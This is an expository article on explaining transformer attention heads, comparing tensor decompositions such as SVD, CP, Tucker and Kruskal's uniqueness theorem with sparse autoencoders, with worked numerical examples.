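# Tensor Decompositions and Sparse Dictionaries as Explanations of Attention

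## What an attention layer computes and what an explanation must cover

Transformers are the neural networks behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It alternates between two kinds of layer. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token position separately, and only attention layers move information between positions. Mechanistic interpretability uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Attention has been hard to explain in this way. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

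Tensor decompositions and sparse dictionaries are two competing families of methods for explaining attention. Tensor decompositions usually start from the weights. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices (a vector has one, a matrix two), and a decomposition rewrites it in terms of simpler pieces. CP and Tucker are the classic schemes. Sparse dictionaries start from activations, the vectors the network computes as it runs on text. A dictionary is a large learned set of directions, a few of which are enough to rebuild any one activation. Which family suits attention better depends partly on what an attention layer computes.

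### One head, two matrices

A transformer holds one vector for each token position, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Because layers only add to it, the residual stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector (its embedding) plus everything earlier layers have added at that position.

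An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head has matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which project a residual-stream vector down to a small number of dimensions $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128, and a matrix $W_O$, which expands the result back to full size. Given the residual stream $x_t$ at each token $t$, the head works as follows.

1. At the destination token $t$ it computes a query, $W_Q x_t$. At every token $s$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key, $W_K x_s$, and a value, $W_V x_s$.
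2. The dot product of the query with each key gives an attention score for that pair of tokens. (Implementations also divide by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, a constant that $W_Q$ can absorb.)
3. A function called softmax turns the scores for token $t$ into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern, $A_{ts}$.
4. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies by $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$.

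Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote these steps in a form that much later work has adopted. If one substitutes the definitions into each other, queries, keys and values drop out, and two matrices remain:

$$\text{score}(t,s) = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

$$\text{output}(t) = \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

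The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from there. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Textbooks usually concatenate the heads' results and multiply by one output matrix, which is equivalent because that matrix can be split into one block per head.

Running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient", as Elhage and colleagues put it, because the products are full-size matrices. But removing the queries and keys helps interpretation, because their individual coordinates are arbitrary. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix $M$ and every key by the inverse transpose of $M$ can change those coordinates, but it leaves every score and $W_{QK}$ the same.

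The score is bilinear, meaning that with one token held fixed, it is linear in the other. It is not linear in the pair, since doubling both vectors quadruples the score. If $x_t = a + b$ and $x_s = c + d$, the score splits exactly into four terms, one for each pairing of a part of $x_t$ with a part of $x_s$. Any way of breaking the residual stream into meaningful parts therefore also breaks the score into meaningful pairs.

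### Where bilinearity ends

The attention pattern is another matter. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{e^{\text{score}(t,s)}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{\text{score}(t,r)}}.$$

A token's attention weight therefore depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Suppose a query attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third token that also scores 2 reduces the first weight to 0.47, although the first token and its score haven't changed. Adding the same constant to all of a query's scores leaves its attention pattern unchanged, so a method can end up explaining parts of the score that have no effect. Elhage and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they tried to compare query-key weights across query tokens and found no clearly right way to normalise them.

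Researchers often work around softmax by running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. In the attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, this makes the output a linear function of the input tokens, so it is easy to trace how each token contributes to the output. However, this method does not explain how the model computes the attention patterns themselves.

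Real models add three complications. First, layer normalisation rescales each residual-stream vector before a head reads it. Most of that operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights, but the scale factor varies from token to token. Second, current models typically represent position with rotary encoding, which acts on queries and keys and leaves the residual stream unchanged, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. It rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position, so a head has in effect a different query-key matrix for every distance between tokens, and the score is bilinear at each fixed distance. Third, some models share keys and values among groups of heads; Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give Llama 3 as an example. The query-key matrices in such a group have the factor $W_K$ in common,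 so these heads overlap even before training.

### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has, which equals the smallest number of rank-one terms (outer products $u v^\top$ of two vectors) that add up to the matrix. $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ each pass through a space of only $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions, so neither can have a rank above $d_{\text{head}}$. In the typical small models of Elhage and colleagues, which have 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so each query-key matrix has 589,824 entries but a rank of at most 64.

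The singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one terms:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{score}(t,s) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, (u_i^\top x_t)(v_i^\top x_s).$$

The $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_i$, and the positive numbers $\sigma_i$ (the singular values) are in decreasing order. Each term can be read as multiplying how strongly the destination token points along $u_i$ by how strongly the source token points along $v_i$. Keeping only the first $k$ terms gives the rank-$k$ approximation with the smallest total squared error over the matrix entries.

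By convention, the SVD measures error over matrix entries, without giving more weight to the entries that the model's input uses often. The perpendicularity of its directions is also a convention of the method, not a discovery about the head. If a head responds to two overlapping properties, such as "is a name" and "is the name of a relative", the SVD cannot return both directions as they are.

### Features, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

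Interpretability researchers want to describe activations in terms of features. A feature here is a direction in activation space that represents one interpretable property, such as "this token is a surname". An activation's component along that direction measures how strongly the property is present. Features would be easy to find if each had its own neuron, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

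The leading explanation is superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each equal 1 with a small probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Both are stored in a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The positive part of $h$ is read as $f_1$, and the positive part of $-h$ as $f_2$. This readout fails only when both features are 1, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p = 0.01$ it recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are, so a nonlinearity is needed to take advantage of sparsity.

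Small networks can learn such arrangements through training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were dense, but stored more than two, with some interference between them, when the features were sparse. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

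The usual tool for pulling such features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation $x$ from one chosen site in the network, such as the residual stream after a given layer, and passes it through an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The vector $z$ is several times longer than $x$, and each of its entries says how much of one dictionary direction (one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) goes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

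$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

averaged over a large body of text. The first term asks for an accurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, and it pushes most of them to zero. What one really wants to penalise is the number of nonzero entries, whose average over tokens goes by the name L0, but a count has no useful gradient for training to follow. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ usually have their length fixed at one. Without that rule the autoencoder could halve $z$ and double the columns, which lowers the penalty and makes nothing sparser.

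As a side effect, the penalty shrinks the entries of $z$ even when the right ones are active. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest entries. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a separate threshold for each entry. An autoencoder eight times as wide as a 768-dimensional stream has 6,144 directions, and a top-k version might use 32 of them on any one token.

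This recipe does not refer to attention. The autoencoder processes one vector at a time, taken from one place, without using the vector of any other token.

### What an explanation has to say

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give an example of an incomplete explanation in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text in which the narrator loves visiting Aunt Sally and, a sentence later, mentions "Aunt" again. The model continued with "Sally". An earlier analysis, which used frozen attention patterns, found that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to the first "Sally" token. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that token. Similarly, saying that the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question because it attends to the "B" option doesn't explain how it picked that option over the others, which was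 the whole task.

An account of attention has to explain why a head attends where it does. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues try several kinds of sparse dictionary on this question and call it the core remaining problem. They also note that sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs don't address it, since the output is computed after the attention weights. Because softmax makes each token's weight depend on every token's score, a full explanation has to cover the tokens that receive little attention as well as the one that receives the most.

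An explanation must also cover what the head moves, and here the query-key and output-value matrices are less separate than they look. Elhage and colleagues found a kind of bug in one-layer models that illustrates this. Suppose a head learns the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key matrix makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep". Its output-value matrix makes attending to "keep" raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must then also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because neither matrix depends on all three words at once. Someone who studied the two matrices separately could describe each perfectly and still miss this error, because it appears only when they act together.

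An explanation must also cover which heads act together. Heads add their outputs, so a task can be spread over several heads, and one head can contribute to many tasks. Researchers call this attention superposition. Heads also work together across layers. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. It can do this only because a head in an earlier layer has already written, at each position, which token came just before. This dependence is easy to miss when each head is studied alone, because the induction head's pattern seems self-explanatory and the earlier head seems only to attend one token back.

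Finally, the account has to match what the model does. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. At an intermediate level, the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation. At the top level, the account correctly predicts the effects of changes that weren't used to fit it. A method can reach the intermediate level without reaching the top, because the reconstruction may produce the right outputs through a different computation. Interpretable-looking results are also weak evidence of a match. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

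### Algebra or sparsity

The case for tensors starts from the form of the computation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, methods built on activations approximate a network with functions of a different form from its own, so the results are hard to trace back to the weights responsible. According to the paper, this makes it difficult to edit the weights with predictable effects, or to predict how the model will behave on text unlike the text studied.

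The complaint seems especially apt for attention. A rank-one term of $W_{QK}$ pairs a direction in one token with a direction in another, so it is the same kind of quantity as the score, and the terms sum exactly to the score. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues were optimistic that "the right kind of matrix decomposition" would make a head's matrices readable when written out over the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, the output-value matrix of a single head has some 2.5 billion entries.

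*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists only three substantive works on interpretability. One analyses MLP layers with a nonlinearity removed, and another adds products of features to a sparse autoencoder. Only the third, TensorLens, covers attention. It rewrites the entire transformer as one tensor with four indices, but that tensor depends on the input, so it describes one run of the model rather than the weights used in every run.

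The opposing view is that finding the meaningful units requires looking at the data, because the algebra of the weights doesn't single them out. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) calls the truncated SVD too restrictive, because activations typically spread over all the available dimensions and a rank-based method misses much of their structure. The SVD of a rank-64 query-key matrix yields at most 64 pairs of directions. If the head responds to several hundred kinds of token pair, most of those pairs of directions must mix several kinds.

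A subtler problem with reading weights directly is that some of the interactions they produce are side effects of overlap between features. Take three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so any two have a dot product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. Suppose a head has learned to match feature 1 with feature 1, and nothing else, so that $W_{QK} = w_1 w_1^\top$. Two tokens that both carry feature 1 get a score of 1, but two tokens that both carry feature 2 also get a score of $\tfrac{1}{4}$, because $w_2$ overlaps with $w_1$. The weights alone don't show that the first score reflects what the head learned to do and the second is a side effect. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard such interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining a model beyond one example at a time. Knowing which features occur together in text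 would help to distinguish the two kinds of interaction, but the matrix doesn't contain that information.

This looks like a strong objection to the SVD but a much weaker one to decomposing weights in general, because a decomposition can have more components than the rank of the matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and allow more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. They apply sparsity to the weights by using data to choose pieces so that only a few matter on any given input. One can also multiply features from a sparse autoencoder through $W_{QK}$, which uses the bilinear form without decomposing any weights. The remaining disagreement is about where the units should come from.

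A method's assumptions shape what it finds. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* argues that the SVD and sparse autoencoders each assume a fixed geometry, and that their results tend to reflect that assumption instead of the data. A procedure that can only return rank-one terms will do so whether or not the head is built from them, so a tidy decomposition is not by itself evidence of whether the head is built that way.

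## Treating all the heads of a layer as one tensor

The main mathematical reason for treating the heads of a layer as one tensor is that several heads constrain the decomposition much more than one head does. Any single query-key matrix of rank two or more can be split into rank-one terms in infinitely many ways. If several heads use the same terms in different proportions, often only one list of terms fits them all. Otherwise, there may be no short list that fits.

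### What a single head leaves open

Multiplying a head's queries by an invertible matrix $M$ and its keys by the inverse transpose of $M$ leaves every attention score unchanged. In a head with 64 dimensions, $M$ has 4,096 adjustable entries. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) concludes that the angle between two query vectors is not a property of the model, because it differs between sets of weights that compute the same function. The transformation acts only inside the head, so it doesn't change the angles between residual-stream vectors.

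Working with $W_{QK}$ removes this freedom. Layers without rotary encoding have hardly any other freedom. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theorem that, under mild conditions, two such layers compute the same function only if their heads have the same query-key and output-value matrices, possibly in a different order.

But splitting $W_{QK}$ into terms brings the freedom back. If $q_i$ and $k_i$ are the $i$-th rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, then $W_{QK} = \sum_i q_i k_i^\top$, and every choice of $M$ gives another list of 64 terms with the same sum. The matrix determines a 64-dimensional subspace for queries, another for keys, and how the two pair up. Any 64 independent directions in the query subspace can be used, and that choice determines the matching key directions. The SVD gives a list in which the query directions are perpendicular to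 one another, and so are the key directions. Singular vectors of real heads may still be readable, but there is no algebraic reason to expect it.

### The stacked tensor and its CP decomposition

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, stacked the query-key matrices of a layer's heads into one array with three indices:

$$T[h,i,j] = W_{QK}^{(h)}[i,j].$$

Here $h$ is the head, $i$ is a coordinate of the destination token's residual-stream vector, and $j$ is a coordinate of the source token's. A layer with 12 heads and a 768-dimensional residual stream gives an array of about 7.1 million entries.

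They stacked the products rather than the query matrices because two heads can compute identical scores with very different matrices. For example, applying the same rotation to a head's queries and keys changes both matrices but not the scores. (The paper adds that the two heads' query matrices could then have orthogonal column spaces, but this is a mistake, since a rotation inside the head doesn't change the column space.) *Tucker Attention* (Klein, Kusch and colleagues, 2026) also stacks the output-value matrices, which gives an array $O[h,i,j]$ where $i$ is a coordinate the head writes and $j$ one it reads. Both papers aim to make models smaller rather than to explain them, but the algebra is the same for both purposes.

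The CP decomposition writes the array as a sum of rank-one terms:

$$T[h,i,j] = \sum_{r=1}^{R} m[h,r]\; a_r[i]\; b_r[j].$$

The idea dates from 1927, according to Liu and Parhi (2023), in *Tensor Decomposition for Model Reduction in Neural Networks*, and the initials come from two names it acquired in 1970, CANDECOMP and PARAFAC. Substituting it into the attention score gives

$$\text{score}_h(t,s) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} m[h,r]\,(a_r^\top x_t)(b_r^\top x_s).$$

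If this held for a layer with a modest $R$, all the heads would share one list of $R$ comparisons, each between one property of the destination token and one property of the source token. The heads would differ only in their head loadings $m[h,r]$, the weight of comparison $r$ in head $h$. A comparison that pairs verbs with earlier plural nouns might have a large weight in one head, a small weight in a second and a negative weight in a third. The heads could still attend to very different tokens, because softmax acts on each head's weighted sum of the comparisons.

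For the output-value array, write $u_r$ for the direction that component $r$ writes, $v_r$ for the direction it reads, and $n[h,r]$ for its loadings. The output of the layer at token $t$ is then

$$\sum_{r} u_r \sum_{s \le t} \Big( \sum_h n[h,r]\, A^{(h)}_{ts} \Big)\,(v_r^\top x_s).$$

The inner bracket is a weighted sum of the heads' attention patterns, so each component has its own effective attention pattern, which may not resemble any single head's. This expresses attention superposition algebraically. Bushnaq and colleagues also expect attention computations to be spread over several heads, and look for components that can span them.

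Decomposing the two arrays separately doesn't show which query-key terms affect which output-value terms, so the bug that makes a head promote "keep … in bay" would be as hard to spot as before.

The existence of a CP decomposition also shows nothing about a layer, because, as Cordonnier and colleagues point out, an exact one always exists once $R$ reaches the number of heads times the head dimension. With 12 heads of dimension 64, for example, 768 terms are enough, because each head can have 64 terms of its own, with a loading of one in that head and zero in the others. A CP decomposition is informative about the layer only if it needs far fewer terms or if several heads share terms.

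### Tucker, higher-order SVD and block terms

The Tucker decomposition allows every query direction to interact with every key direction:

$$T[h,i,j] = \sum_{p,q,r} G[p,q,r]\; C[h,p]\; A[i,q]\; B[j,r].$$

$G$ is a small core array, and $C$, $A$ and $B$ are factor matrices for the head, query and key indices. The Tucker ranks are the smallest numbers of columns these matrices can have for the decomposition to hold. CP is the special case where all three ranks are equal and the core is zero except where $p=q=r$.

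If a layer had small Tucker ranks, all its heads would read their queries from one small subspace and their keys from another. Each head's matrix would be a mixture of a few basic ways of pairing the two. This structure is weaker and less specific than CP's. Multiplying $A$ by an invertible matrix and the core by its inverse leaves the tensor unchanged, so Tucker identifies shared subspaces but no directions within them. For this reason, *Tensor Methods for Language Models* recommends CP over Tucker when the factors themselves are supposed to be meaningful.

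Klein and colleagues show that the usual kinds of attention are all Tucker decompositions. With $H$ heads and a residual stream of $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions, ordinary multi-head attention has Tucker ranks of up to $(H, d_{\text{model}}, d_{\text{model}})$. If groups of heads share keys, the last rank falls to the number of distinct key heads times the head dimension. None of the usual designs reduces the rank of the head index. Saying that a layer has a Tucker decomposition is therefore as uninformative as saying that it has a CP decomposition, unless the ranks are small.

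The higher-order SVD chooses one Tucker decomposition by ordinary matrix methods.

1. For the query index, lay the heads' matrices side by side in one wide matrix and take its left singular vectors.
2. For the key index, do the same with the transposed matrices.
3. For the head index, write out each head's matrix as a single long row, stack the rows, and again take the left singular vectors.
4. Multiply $T$ by the transposes of these three sets of vectors to get the core.

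The method produces a list of query directions ranked by how much weight the whole layer puts on them, with similar lists for keys and for combinations of heads. It is easy to compute and requires few choices. But it forces the directions to be perpendicular, as the SVD of a single head does.

A block-term decomposition is a sum of small Tucker decompositions. The version that seems to suit attention best gives each block one loading per head:

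$$T[h,i,j] = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m[h,k]\,\big(A_k B_k^\top\big)[i,j],$$

where $A_k$ and $B_k$ have $L_k$ columns each. Here the heads would share comparisons that take up several dimensions at once. Yao and colleagues mention an example of a feature that might call for this: some models represent the days of the week on a circle, for which no single direction is enough. Lee and colleagues also describe the interpretable parts of query-key space as low-rank subspaces, not single directions. With $L_k = 1$ throughout, block terms reduce to CP. Ordinary multi-head attention is a block-term decomposition too, with one block of rank 64 per head.

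### Two heads that share two terms

A small example shows how two heads can settle what one leaves open. Take two query directions, $a=(1,0)$ and $c=(0.6,0.8)$, which are about 53 degrees apart, and two key directions, $b=(1,0)$ and $d=(0,1)$. Both heads use the pairs $ab^\top$ and $cd^\top$, in different proportions:

$$W_1 = 2ab^\top + cd^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = ab^\top + 3cd^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1.8 \\ 0 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

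Suppose we have only the two matrices and want to recover the four vectors. $W_1$ alone isn't enough, because it also equals $(1,0)(2,0.6)^\top + (0,1)(0,0.8)^\top$, which has a different query direction in place of $c$. Its left singular vectors don't recover $a$ and $c$ either, since the nearest ones are about 7 degrees from $a$ and 44 degrees from $c$. For $W_2$, the nearest are about 40 degrees from $a$ and 3 degrees from $c$. The two sets of singular vectors are about 43 degrees apart, so a researcher who used them to compare the heads could easily conclude that the heads have little in common.

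Multiplying one matrix by the inverse of the other gives the right answer:

$$W_1 W_2^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1.25 \\ 0 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of this matrix are exactly $a$ and $c$. The eigenvalues, 2 and 1/3, are the ratios of the loadings in the two heads. To see why, put $a$ and $c$ in the columns of a matrix $A$, and $b$ and $d$ in the columns of $B$. Then $W_1 = A D_1 B^\top$ and $W_2 = A D_2 B^\top$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices of loadings, and

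$$W_1 W_2^{-1} = A\, D_1 D_2^{-1} A^{-1}.$$

The key directions cancel, leaving an eigendecomposition with eigenvectors $a$ and $c$. The same calculation with both matrices transposed gives $b$ and $d$ with the same two eigenvalues, so each key direction can be matched to its query direction by eigenvalue. This works even if the directions are not perpendicular.

The method depends on the ratios being different. If $W_2$ were half of $W_1$, the product would be twice the identity matrix, and every vector would be an eigenvector. If the ratios are different but close, a small error in the weights can change the eigenvectors a lot.

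Two heads cannot always be written with the same two rank-one terms. If $W_1$ is the identity and $W_2$ is a quarter turn, $W_1 W_2^{-1}$ has no real eigenvectors, and the heads need three terms. Liu and Parhi list both two and three as typical ranks of a 2 × 2 × 2 array, meaning that each occurs with positive probability when the entries are random. A third head can share the same two terms only if $W_3 W_2^{-1}$ has the same eigenvectors as $W_1 W_2^{-1}$. So the hypothesis that heads share a short list of terms can be false, unlike the claim that a single head is a sum of rank-one terms, which is always true.

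### Kruskal's theorem

The same argument works for any number of heads and terms. A CP decomposition is unique if the query vectors $a_r$ are linearly independent, the key vectors $b_r$ are linearly independent, and no two terms have proportional head loadings. "Unique" here means up to reordering the terms and moving constant factors between the vectors of a term. Rhodes (2009), in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, proves this case with the eigenvector argument, using a weighted sum of all the slices of the tensor as the matrix to invert. Using the sum matters for attention because a single head's query-key matrix, with rank 64 in 768 dimensions, has no inverse.

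The condition on loadings is necessary. If two terms have proportional loadings, every head contains them in the same proportion. Their combination is a rank-two matrix, which one can split into two rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways.

Joseph Kruskal proved a more general result in 1977, prompted by a statistical problem in psychometrics. Define the k-rank of a set of vectors as the largest $k$ such that every $k$ of them are linearly independent. Let $k_m$, $k_a$ and $k_b$ be the k-ranks of the loading vectors, the query vectors and the key vectors of a decomposition with $R$ terms. If

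$$k_m + k_a + k_b \ge 2R + 2,$$

then no decomposition has fewer than $R$ terms, and this is the only one with $R$. When the query vectors and the key vectors are each independent, $k_a = k_b = R$, and the condition reduces to $k_m \ge 2$, which is the requirement that no two terms have proportional loadings. The general version tolerates some dependence among the queries or keys if the loadings are varied enough.

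Rhodes's proof works over an arbitrary field, so it doesn't use lengths or angles. This is the main difference from the SVD, whose directions depend on the requirement that they be orthogonal. Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) replaces the k-ranks with ordinary ranks and can prove uniqueness in some cases that Kruskal's condition doesn't cover.

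### What this gives in a real layer

In the exact 768-term decomposition that gives each of 12 heads 64 terms to itself, all of a head's terms have proportional loadings, so the theorem doesn't apply. A lemma in Rhodes's paper still applies if the 768 query vectors are linearly independent and the 768 key vectors are too. It implies that the subspaces spanned by each head's terms are unique, although the directions within them aren't.

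In such a layer, every exact decomposition into 768 terms has 64 terms for each head and none that two heads share, so it only recovers the heads already in the architecture. Shared terms can appear only if the heads' queries or keys overlap, if the decomposition uses more terms than necessary, or if it is an approximation with fewer than 768 terms. Whether trained heads overlap enough for a good approximation is an empirical question.

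The standard algorithm for approximating a tensor, alternating least squares, starts from a guess, holds two of the three sets of vectors fixed while it solves for the other, and repeats this for each set in turn until the fit stops improving. The user has to choose the number of terms, $R$, because computing the true rank of a tensor is NP-hard (no efficient method is known, and probably none exists). Some tensors have no best approximation with $R$ terms, because the fit keeps improving as two terms, nearly identical except for their opposite signs, grow without limit and cancel each other. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) rules out one version of this problem by showing that a tensor that meets Kruskal's condition is not a limit of tensors with fewer terms.

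The best 101-term approximation of a matrix can keep all the terms of the best 100-term approximation and add one. This isn't generally true of tensors, and Liu and Parhi note that subtracting the best rank-one term can even raise a tensor's rank. A direction that appears at one value of $R$ may therefore be gone at the next. Kruskal's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the fitted tensor, not to the model's weights. Finding the same directions over a range of values of $R$ and from different starting guesses would be reassuring.

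### More features than dimensions

Superposition makes uniqueness harder to guarantee. In a layer with 12 heads and 768 dimensions, $k_a$ and $k_b$ can't exceed 768 and $k_m$ can't exceed 12, so Kruskal's condition can hold for at most 773 terms. *Kruskal's theorem* (2009) notes that for an array with three indices of equal length $n$, the condition can hold for up to $\tfrac{3}{2}n - 1$ terms. The limit for attention is only slightly above 768 because the layer has so few heads. The sparse autoencoder described earlier has 6,144 directions for a residual stream of the same size, far more than 773.

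Sharing keys between heads tightens the limit. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, 32 query heads and 8 key heads of 128 dimensions each, so it has at most 1,024 independent key directions. Since $k_a$ can't exceed the number of terms $R$, and $k_m$ can't exceed 32, Kruskal's condition can hold for at most 1,054 terms. If the query matrices together use all 4,096 dimensions, an exact decomposition needs at least 4,096 terms, so the theorem can't certify that any exact decomposition of that layer is unique, even before one takes rotary encoding into account.

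*Kruskal's theorem* also argues that only a decomposition of minimal length can be unique, since splitting a term in two turns a shorter decomposition into a longer one. The query-key tensor of the 12-head layer has rank at most 768, so any exact decomposition into more than 768 rank-one terms is one of infinitely many, and a better uniqueness theorem would not change that.

If the heads compare several thousand superposed features, algebra alone cannot identify those features from the query-key weights. Identifying them requires a further criterion, such as how the model behaves on text or a preference for terms that are rarely active together. This seems to me the most serious limit on the argument from uniqueness, because interpretability researchers most need help when features are superposed.

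### Token distance as a fourth index

With rotary encoding, a head's query-key matrix depends on the distance $\Delta = t - s$ between the two tokens:

$$W_{QK}(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K.$$

As Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, set out, $R(\Delta)$ rotates successive pairs of coordinates, each pair at its own frequency. A 64-dimensional head has 32 such planes. If $q_1, q_2$ and $k_1, k_2$ are the query and key directions of a plane with frequency $\varphi$, its contribution is

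$$\cos(\Delta\varphi)\,\big(q_1k_1^\top + q_2k_2^\top\big) + \sin(\Delta\varphi)\,\big(q_2k_1^\top - q_1k_2^\top\big).$$

The stacked array becomes $T[h,i,j,\Delta]$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two tokens. Terms that fit it well at one distance may fit badly at another, so a decomposition of the plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$, which is the slice at $\Delta = 0$, describes only a token attending to itself.

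The extra index also helps because a head's planes appear in different proportions at different distances, much as the terms in the example appeared in different proportions in the two heads. Tran and colleagues prove that the freedom to transform queries and keys shrinks to one nonzero complex number per plane, which for a 64-dimensional head means 64 real numbers instead of 4,096. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) describes the same freedom as a rotation and a rescaling within each plane.

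A single rotary head can therefore be decomposed in far fewer equivalent ways than a head without rotary encoding. But the planes correspond to positional frequencies that the designers chose, and a feature may involve more than one frequency. Klein and colleagues make their Tucker format compatible with rotary encoding by moving the rotation into a key space that all heads share. This changes the rotation frequencies, so the method works for training new models but doesn't exactly describe existing ones.

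### What softmax ignores

Because softmax ignores any amount added to all of a query's scores, each query in each head has one arbitrary constant, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) spells out. Cordonnier and colleagues found a simple consequence in models that add bias vectors $\beta_Q$ and $\beta_K$ to their queries and keys. The score then has four parts:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s + \beta_Q^\top W_K x_s + x_t^\top W_Q^\top \beta_K + \beta_Q^\top \beta_K.$$

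The last two terms don't depend on the source token $s$, so they cancel in the softmax. Deleting the key bias from any such model therefore doesn't change its behaviour.

The same can happen inside $W_{QK}$. Suppose every token's residual-stream vector has the same component along some key direction $b$. A term $ab^\top$ then adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, so it doesn't change the attention pattern, however large it is. This is consistent with the theorem Tran and colleagues start from, which concerns layers that agree on every possible input, because real activations cover only some of those inputs.

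A decomposition that minimises the error over weight entries does not account for this, and its largest terms may describe something with no effect. Errors in the scores can be just as misleading. For the earlier query with scores of 2 and 0, an approximation that makes both scores too high by 5 has a total squared error of 50 but leaves the attention weights unchanged. One that lowers the first score by 1 and raises the second by 1 has a total squared error of only 2 but makes the two attention weights equal.

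Subtracting each query's mean score before measuring the error removes the arbitrary constant. The corrected error still differs from the error in attention weights, because an error in a very low score barely changes the weights unless it raises that score a great deal. The output-value tensor has no such constant, and an error in it enters the residual stream directly, in proportion to how much the head attends to the token.

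## Different meanings of low rank in attention

Much of the case for tensors depends on the claim that attention is low-rank. Research papers use that phrase for at least five different properties:

1. Each head's query-key and output-value matrices have a rank no higher than the head dimension.
2. Within that limit, a trained head's matrix puts most of its weight on a few directions.
3. The heads of a layer share directions, so the stacked tensor is simpler than the heads taken separately.
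4. The layer's outputs fill only part of the residual stream.
5. The attention pattern for a given text, written as a tokens-by-tokens matrix, is close to a matrix of low rank.

Decomposing all the heads together is useful only if the heads share directions. The other four properties can all hold in a layer whose heads share no directions.

### A limit set by the architecture

The limit on rank restricts what a head can compute. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi cite earlier work by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who found that dividing the queries and keys among many small heads limits what each head can express, and that larger heads remove the problem. But the limit on rank applies to every head, trained or not, so it doesn't show what a particular head has learned.

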